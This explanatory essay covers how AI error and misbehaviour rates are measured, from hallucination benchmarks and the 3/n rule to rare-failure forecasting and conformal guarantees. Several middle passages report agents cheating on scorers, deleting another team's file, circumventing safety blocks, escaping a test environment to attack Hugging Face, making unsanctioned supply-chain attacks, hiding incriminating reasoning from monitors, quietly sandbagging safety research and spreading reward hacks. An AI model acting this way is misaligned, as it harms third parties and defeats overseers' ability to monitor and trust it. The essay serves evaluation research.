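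OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because it chose test conversations that were especially likely to cause hallucinations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra's replies were substantially less likely than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to contain any error or to repeat the reported one. OpenAI expects the error rates in this test to be much higher than in ordinary use.

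The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports results of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but it doesn't define the benchmark or its denominator. The figures may measure how often the models misdescribe their own capabilities rather than how often they make factual errors, because the announcement also says that Astra is three times less likely to misdescribe its capabilities, which is close to the ratio between the two figures.

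*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Astra's figure changed from 4.2 to 2 percent around the launch and then back to 4.2. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version and the test setup. That explanation is reasonable, but variation of that size could account for the whole difference between 2 and 4.2 percent. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't include the number of test items.

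For AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, a comparable measure is how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8 percent. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to finish a task. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

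The 0.8 percent figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so the model might have cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Still, rates on the same test ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, so the choice of model makes a big difference. The comparison doesn't show how much of that difference comes from tuning, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

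### When one rate falls and another doesn't

A chatbot that refuses everything never gives a harmful reply, so developers also need to measure unnecessary refusals. Safety can improve without increasing them. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones.

Improvement can also be uneven across closely related tests. In one OpenAI evaluation, where a second model had just blocked an agent's command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs and Astra never did. In another, where the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training, so the results are decent evidence that the training carried over to new situations. But the first result alone might have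 suggested that Astra always respects restrictions.

A rate can rise on one test while falling on another. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding system. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of cases and Astra in none.

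But the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated cybersecurity evaluations, Astra went beyond its instructions and attacked outside software suppliers more often than Sol did. The institute had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, but OpenAI also ran its test without production safeguards, so the filters don't explain why the two tests' results differ. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests offered different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI says that a rate of zero on its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

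Sometimes the tuning also affects the measurement. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on its employees' coding tasks, and a judge raised about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol. The judge identified misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

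A judge that catches 80 percent of one model's failures but 40 percent of the next model's will flag the second model half as often, even if both fail equally often. There is no evidence that this explains all of Astra's improvement, and OpenAI based its concerns largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the possibility makes the 53 percent harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute similarly treats its measurements of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

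These tests also don't measure a model's effort. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning. An agent can respect every restriction and still quietly do a bad job, so a developer who tracks only broken restrictions would miss this.

### Prompts outside the tests

A measured rate can also change because the model's surroundings change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated. Even when it showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent did.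 Cheating also carried over to new problems. When given an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only an empty record.

The agents had the same training in all of these conditions, and only the text in their prompts differed. A test of one agent working alone would have missed most of the problem.

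Longer tasks can reveal new failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It used those failures to build new tests, improve the training and add monitoring before restoring limited access. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but somebody has to notice each new kind of failure first.

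The changes that tuning makes to a model's probabilities often carry over to prompts outside the training data, but neither REINFORCE nor RePULSe puts an upper limit on the error rate for an untested prompt. If the pharmacy tunes its chatbot on questions about adults' doses, the chatbot may well make fewer errors about children's doses too, but the pharmacy can't confirm this from the training or from a low error rate on adults' questions.

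## Measure the error rate, including failures too rare to see

Since training puts no upper limit on the error rate, the pharmacy has to measure it. If the chatbot answers n independent test questions without a mistake, the pharmacy can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. A claim of at most one error in 100 answers is therefore easy to support, but a claim of one in 10,000 is laborious, and one in a billion is close to impossible. Researchers have started to estimate the probability of failures that rare without waiting for them to happen, but their estimates depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

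### What a clean test shows

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose with probability p on every question, and each reply is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no wrong doses is then 1 − p for one question and (1 − p)ⁿ for n questions. If p is 1 in 100, a test of 299 questions has just under a 5 percent chance of showing no wrong doses. A company that sees none in 299 replies can therefore reject an error rate of 1 in 100 or more at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

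For any n, the highest error rate that the company can't reject is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them at a million answers a day | Failures this rate allows at a million answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
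| 1 in 100 | 299 | 26 seconds | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 43 minutes | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 8.2 years | 0.001, or one every 2.7 years |

The 95 percent is a property of the method. If the true error rate is above the limit, fewer than 5 percent of such tests will come out clean. (The 99 percent interval mentioned earlier is stricter, so it gives a higher limit for the same test.)

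A chatbot's true error rate has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5 percent chance of answering 29,956 questions without an error. For a 90 percent chance, its error rate has to be about 1 in 284,000. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a company that wants to allow for one failure needs about 47,000 questions. It should decide this before the test starts, because a tester who keeps adding questions until the results look good will get limits that are wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

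### When the 3/n rule gives the wrong limit

The n in 3/n counts independent trials. Suppose the pharmacy writes 300 questions and asks each one 100 times. That makes 30,000 replies, but if the chatbot gets any given question either always right or always wrong, they count as only 300 trials. The limit is then 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Rewording the questions doesn't help much if the chatbot is wrong about the medicine, because it will probably make the same mistake in every version.

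The company also has to recognise failures when they happen. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 10 of them wrong, and an AI grader checks every reply. The grader catches 80 percent of the wrong replies but also flags 1 percent of the right ones. It flags 8 wrong replies and about 100 right ones, so the error rate appears to be 1.08 percent, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1 percent.

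A company that knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct for them:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

In this example, the formula gives (0.0108 − 0.01) ÷ (0.8 − 0.01), or about 0.1 percent, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers. If the company's figure for the false alarm rate is off by up to 0.05 percentage points, the formula can give anything from 0.04 to 0.16 percent. Measuring the false alarm rate that precisely would require checking the grader's verdicts on about 150,000 correct replies.

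Having a pharmacist read the 108 flagged replies is much cheaper and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the two errors that the grader missed. If the grader catches 80 percent of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean test is 3/(0.8n), so 30,000 trials support a claim of only one in 8,000. Even that assumes that the grader is equally likely to miss any error. If it doesn't account for a certain syrup coming in two strengths, it may pass every mistake about that syrup, and more trials won't reveal those mistakes.

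Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the questions in the test and the questions customers ask. Suppose 1 percent of customers write in a language that the company left out of the test. In the worst case, the chatbot gets all of their questions wrong, so even after 30,000 trials without an error, the company can claim only that the overall error rate is at most about one in 100. To claim one in 10,000 without assuming anything about untested questions, the company would have to know that those questions make up well under one in 10,000 of all questions.

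A clean test also applies only to the version tested. If the company changes the model, its instructions or the table of doses, even to fix an error, the count of clean trials goes back to zero, unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the answers. A developer who trains the chatbot to avoid an error and then runs the same questions again will probably get a clean result, but the chatbot may only have learned to answer those questions.

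### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. It also gives an idea of how closely related a model's errors are. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, argue that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how often it makes mistakes on simple things.

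The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One image prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

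Kelly and colleagues use two kinds of score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single try. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts are right. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@4 = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99 percent, and

pass^4 = 0.9⁴ = 65.61 percent.

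The main measure, family pass^4, is stricter still. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. Family pass@4 instead gives credit if the model solves the family at least once.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, with six samples per prompt and no web search or code. The top five scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries and 100 percent on family pass@4. On family pass^4, they scored 80.5 to 92.4 percent, averaging 85.8 percent. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. Faisal gives family pass^4 scores of 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6 percent. Across all 18, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

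These drops are smaller than independent errors would produce. A model with 97.8 percent accuracy and independent errors would get all 16 answers right in 0.978¹⁶ of families, or about 70 percent. Astra did so in 92.4 percent. For the top five, accuracies of 96 to 98 percent would give scores of roughly 52 to 72 percent if errors were independent.

The models do better than that because their errors bunch together in a few families. Astra got 2.2 percent of answers wrong, but only 7.6 percent of families had any wrong answers among their 16. Those families averaged between four and five wrong answers each, or 29 percent. If the errors were independent, about 30 percent of families would have had a wrong answer, usually just one. A tester therefore can't treat 16 answers from one family as 16 independent trials. Kelly and colleagues allow for this bunching in their confidence intervals. Rojas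 reports that the team recalculated the scores 10,000 times, each time drawing whole families at random instead of single prompts.

Problems with visual perception caused 73 percent of wrong answers, including 31 percent from misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23 percent from miscounted objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these problems than with text and symbols.

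Kelly and colleagues picked prompts that models had already failed, so the scores are not error rates for everyday easy questions. At least one of five slightly older models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it tends to make failures look more common than they are. The selection may also affect the ranking, because two of the five older models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from earlier ones by the same company, the exam may be a little harder for Google's and Anthropic's models.

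People also get some of the questions wrong. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but the raters' average accuracy was 90.8 percent, lower than the top models' accuracy on a single try. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get all 16 answers in a family right about 21 percent of the time, though people's errors probably cluster too.

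Even a perfect score wouldn't have supported a very strong claim. With no mistakes in 136 families, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 2.2 percent for the share of similar families in which a model would make at least one mistake.

### Why testing can't establish one failure in a billion

Engineers faced the limits of testing long before chatbots existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, it would take over a million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

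Combining several less reliable programs does not remove the need for extensive testing. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion runs. But Butler and Finelli argued that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the failures are independent would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

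The same objection applies when a company uses one AI model to check another. Kelly and colleagues' two example prompts made models from more than one company fail, so multiplying a chatbot's error rate by its checker's miss rate could greatly underestimate the rate of undetected errors.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which starts from what someone believes before the test and updates it with the results. Suppose that all failure rates seem equally plausible at first. After t hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another s hours is

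t ÷ (t + s).

If s equals t, this is one half. A chatbot that has given a million good answers therefore has about an even chance of giving another million without a bad one. For a 99 percent chance, it would need to have given about 99 million good answers.

Someone who knows that the system is well designed can reasonably start with more confidence. But anyone who is confident in a failure rate of one in a billion after a short test must have been nearly that confident before it. Their confidence then rests mostly on their earlier reasons, which also need checking.

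Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/n rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To show reliably that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, that fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

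Chatbots are much easier to test than aircraft or cars, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a failed test doesn't hurt anyone. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent, three billion replies cost $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. It would be harder to find three billion independent questions that match what customers will ask. The company would also have to know that well under one in a billion of its customers' questions will be of a kind it didn't test. And it would have to finish testing before it wanted to replace the model.

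This argument applies to testing and doesn't rule out other evidence. A developer can show that a masked word won't appear without running three billion trials. But a wrong dose is harder to mask, so a company that wants to promise no more than one error in a billion has to find another way to estimate the rate.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A prompt that causes a failure once in 50 replies and one that causes a failure once in a billion will usually both pass a single trial, so one trial rarely distinguishes them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

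One way to measure the error rate is to draw many replies to the same prompt and count how many show the unwanted behaviour. If that behaviour is a particular sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens. This works even when the sentence is very unlikely, because the tester doesn't have to wait for it to appear.

As a company handles more prompts, the worst one so far tends to get worse. To predict how fast this happens, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events like record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number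 of prompts they expect in use.

The pattern is easier to see in −ln p, which shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, a factor of two in this made-up example.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance of a bad reply to that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |
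| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | more than 1 in 3 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once might well see no failures, but the forecast is that among 100,000 prompts, one will cause a failure more than a third of the times it is sent.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were for Anthropic models from 2024 and mostly concerned the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence.

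The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent for forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. Some forecasts were much further off, so the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities themselves were tiny, so the average error in percentage points was less than two. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

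Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If 500,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is over 99 percent. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to forecast this total risk, with an average error of a factor of about 20.

A specific sentence is only a rough stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the text. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword were off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted that some prompt would work more than half the time.

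The researchers also tested prompts that weren't attacks. A model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and each assistant answered multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as seeking more power. The researchers forecast how likely the worst instructions would make that choice, and their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad option more likely than the good one.

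These forecasts are useful, but they aren't statistical guarantees. They depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and on the line staying straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three powers of ten beyond the test. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but checking that would be extremely expensive. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so the results don't cover people who change tactics when a model refuses.

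Some failures don't follow any trend. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless a prompt contains a secret password, in which case it always misbehaves. If none of the test prompts contains the password, the test scores contain no evidence of this failure, and the straight line won't predict it, however well it fits those scores.

### Estimating probabilities from a model's internals

A tester can sometimes learn more by looking inside the network. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods that do this with methods that search for inputs that cause a failure. The experiments fed three small models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code. A model "failed" when it ranked a chosen token as the most likely to come next.

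Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They worked out the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, usually too few for even one failure to occur by chance.

Their search methods use importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in testing and then corrects the estimate to compensate. Suppose a model fails only when a certain word appears, and the word appears in one input in a million. A tester can create a set of inputs, half of which contain the word. Since the word is 500,000 times more common in this set than in normal use, each failure counts as only 1/500,000 of a failure. If the model fails on every input containing the word, half the inputs fail, and the estimated failure rate is 0.5 ÷ 500,000, or one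 in a million, which is correct.

The tester doesn't know which words cause the failure, so Wu and Hilton use gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the chosen token's score. One version raises the probability of tokens that increase this score, treating each position separately. Another changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that increase the score only in combination. The first, simpler version did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

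The alternative is to estimate the probability of failure without finding a failing input. Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the network's activations, which are the numbers it has computed just before it scores the tokens. QLD splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

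For example, suppose a failure requires both parts to be extreme, and each part is extreme once in 30,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, a tester will see each part extreme about twice, but will almost certainly never see both at once. QLD combines the extreme parts and estimates that the failure occurs about once in 900 million runs. That is right if the parts are independent. But QLD only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is weaker, so they may still tend to be extreme at the same time.

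In the experiments, both methods that search for failures beat QLD, which looks inside the network. QLD beat a simple bell-curve method, which was barely better than giving the same well-chosen guess for every token.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in internal methods because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would never find such an input, but the output's probability is easy to estimate because a hash function's outputs behave as if they were random. A model with a secret password might be a similar case, if its internals revealed something that no search could find.

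Some methods in the comparison often estimated a probability of zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula couldn't handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities for a real system. They propose a scoring formula that gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero and lets the tester decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

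Parulekar and Liu also propose an internal method that treats a very rare event as a series of fairly common steps. If each of nine steps has a one in ten chance of following from the last, the whole series has a probability of one in a billion. The method starts with a collection of the network's activations and keeps those that pass a threshold for how close they come to causing the failure. It copies these, varies the copies slightly, raises the threshold and repeats until some of them cause the failure. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares that passed each threshold.

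The method uses a fitted distribution to keep the variations close to activations that real inputs could produce, so a bad fit leads to a bad estimate. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, QLD could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer QLD, while one who needs to limit false alarms might prefer the new method.

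All of these experiments concern a single token in models with at most four layers. A developer worried about one token could more simply mask it, but a wrong dose can appear in thousands of different phrasings, each many tokens long. Wu and Hilton suggest that a tester could define such a failure as any reply that a second model flags. This would let the methods deal with failures of meaning, but they would then estimate how often the checker flags a reply, including false alarms. If the true probability of a failure were one in a billion, one false alarm per million replies would make the estimate about a thousand times too high.

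## Attach a statistical guarantee to the answers

The methods for estimating rare failures try to estimate how often a chatbot's answers are wrong without changing them. A developer can also choose a tolerable error rate and withhold enough of the text to reach it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, does this with a proof that requires no assumptions about how the model works. But the guarantee holds only on average across prompts, and meeting the target can mean deleting most of what the model wrote.

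### A threshold from 99 examples

Suppose a courier company has a program that predicts how many minutes each delivery will take. The company wants to give customers a range that contains the true duration 90 percent of the time. It takes 99 past deliveries that played no part in building the program and scores each one by how many minutes the prediction was off. It uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. If the threshold is 12 minutes and the program predicts 40 minutes for the next delivery, the company quotes 28 to 52 minutes.

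This works because the next delivery brings the total to 100, and its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The range misses the true time only if the new error is one of the ten largest, which has a probability of 10 percent.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases wouldn't change the statistics. Deliveries drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable, but 99 old deliveries made in summer and a new one made in a snowstorm are not. The program doesn't have to be accurate. If it predicts badly, its large errors will make the range very wide, but the range will contain the true time just as often.

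In general, with n labelled examples and a tolerated risk of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If no two scores are equal, then

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where coverage is the probability that the promise holds for the next case. With 99 examples and a risk of 10 percent, the formula puts coverage between 90 and 91 percent. It is exactly 90 percent here because no rounding was necessary. With 95 examples, the company would have to round 86.4 up to 87, which gives a coverage of 87/96, or 90.6 percent.

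The 90 percent is also an average over all the sets of 99 deliveries the company might have picked. If it happens to pick unusually easy ones, the threshold will be too low for every later customer. With 99 examples, there is about a 95 percent chance that the true coverage is between 83 and 95 percent. More examples narrow this range.

Guaranteeing a low risk takes many labelled examples, because the lowest risk the method can guarantee with n examples is 1/(n + 1). A risk of one in 10,000 therefore takes at least 9,999 examples, still about a third of the 30,000 or so that a failure-free test needs.

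### Dropping doubtful claims

A written reply has no obvious equivalent of a range like "28 to 52 minutes", but a system can give the user several replies. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024) use labelled examples to decide when to stop generating replies, so that the set probably contains at least one acceptable reply. This is useful to a programmer who can test five versions of some code, but less useful to a pharmacy customer who can't tell which of five doses is right.

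In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead make a single reply less specific. Their example is where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, but "Kentucky" is also true, and would still be true if he had been born on another farm in the state. A vaguer reply is therefore like a wider range of delivery times.

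In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a reply and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more replies to the same prompt, and each claim's score is the number of those replies that contain it. To set the threshold, people check every claim in a set of calibration replies, and the developer records the highest score of any false claim in each reply. With 99 replies and a tolerated risk of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores. The system then keeps only claims that score above it. A new reply keeps a false claim only if its highest-scoring false claim is above the threshold, and by the courier's argument the probability of that is at most 10 percent.

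Suppose the pharmacy's threshold comes out at 3 and its chatbot drafts a reply about paracetamol.

| Claim | True? | Score out of 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relieves pain and fever | Yes | 5 | Kept |
| Adults can take up to 4,000 milligrams a day | Yes | 4 | Kept |
| Adults should wait at least four hours between doses | Yes | 3 | Dropped |
| It first went on sale in 1931 | No | 1 | Dropped |

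The system has removed the false claim, but it has also removed a true one that the customer needed.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on 50 biographies, 50 questions people had typed into Google and 50 maths problems. Only 25 to 30 percent of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80 percent by removing around half of the claims. On the Google questions, it raised the share of fully correct replies from roughly 75 to 90 percent by removing about a quarter of the claims. On the maths problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only about 10 percent. Most of the biographies lost some detail but stayed readable. One about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

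They also split each set of 50 in half 1,000 times, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. The results closely matched the target on average, but individual splits varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, as expected from sets of 25.

### Why 90 percent on average can mean 9 percent for some prompts

Suppose 90 percent of customers ask easy questions and 10 percent ask hard ones. If the system's replies are fully correct for 99 percent of the easy questions and 9 percent of the hard ones, the overall rate is

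0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90.

The 90 percent guarantee holds, but anyone with a hard question gets a reply that is almost always wrong somewhere.

Real differences are smaller but still substantial. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3, a small Google model with 12 billion parameters, write 300 texts on each of eight topics. They set a target of 80 percent and compared a single threshold with one that adapts to the prompt.

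| Topic | Fully correct with one threshold | Fully correct with adaptive thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | 88% | 80% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% |
| Books | 86% | 81% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% |
| Events | 74% | 78% |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% |

For the adaptive version, they trained a small neural network to predict from the prompt how strict the threshold should be. They then divided each claim's score by that prediction and used separate labelled texts to find a single threshold for the adjusted scores. The average distance from the target fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than one. This improvement was measured in experiments and isn't guaranteed. Their theorem still guarantees 80 percent only on average over all prompts, and it would hold even if the network's predictions were useless.

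Nobody can turn this into an exact guarantee for each prompt without further assumptions. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, credit this impossibility result to Vladimir Vovk and to Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues. The difficulty is easy to see with text, because a customer's exact question has usually never come up before. However well the system did on other questions, this one could be an exception, and a guarantee without assumptions has to allow for that. (A filter that deletes every claim never lets a false one through, but nobody would want to use it.)

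Ye and colleagues aim for something in between. Their system draws several answers, has a second model score them, and returns a list of those that pass a threshold. The threshold depends on chosen features of the prompt, such as how poorly the second model rated the answers on average. Harder prompts get a looser threshold, so their lists tend to be longer. If the features record which group a prompt belongs to, the theorem guarantees that the list will contain a right answer at the target rate within each group, on average, but this guarantee doesn't extend to groups the developer didn't include.

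In the main experiments on real questions, the features were mostly smooth measures of difficulty, so the theorem didn't cover every group in the results. On school maths problems with a 95 percent target, the list contained a right answer 88.5 percent of the time for the worst of five difficulty groups, up from 79.9 percent with a single threshold. But a much simpler method, returning only the top-rated answer, did about as well. It was right 96.4 percent of the time overall and 86.5 percent in the worst group. The lists averaged 2.35 answers and contained a right one 94.8 percent of the time overall, so most people would surely prefer the single answer.

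The version with the shorter lists also cuts them off early, which the theorem doesn't account for. On trivia questions, it reached only 76.2 percent against a target of 80 percent.

### Choosing a whole reply or none

Deleting claims can leave gaps in a text, which is especially bad for a mathematical solution. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps or rejects whole replies instead. The system draws 20 replies and scores each one by multiplying the confidence scores of its claims. A reply with ten claims that each score 0.95 gets about 0.60, which makes sense because a longer reply has more chances to be wrong. The system rejects replies that score below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random, or abstains.

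In the experiments, abstention starts with a weight of 10 percent and the 20 replies share the other 90 equally. If all 20 pass, the system abstains 10 percent of the time. If four pass, they have a combined weight of 18 percent, so the system abstains with probability 10/28, or about 36 percent. If none pass, it always abstains. In effect, this shifts the model's probabilities towards its more reliable replies.

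Abstentions count as correct, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the target is at most 10 false replies in 100 and the system abstains 50 times. It can give 10 false replies among the 50 it writes, an error rate of 20 percent. The guarantee also applies only to choosing from a limited batch of replies. For the model's full distribution, Emmenegger and colleagues prove only that the risk meets the target in the limit, as the number of replies per calibration prompt grows.

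On maths problems with high targets, their system gave complete solutions with the right final answer much more often than a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's method. The results for biographies were mixed. An AI judge gave the new system lower marks overall because the judge rated trimmed biographies above refusals. Of the biographies the new system wrote, a slightly smaller share were entirely true than with trimming.

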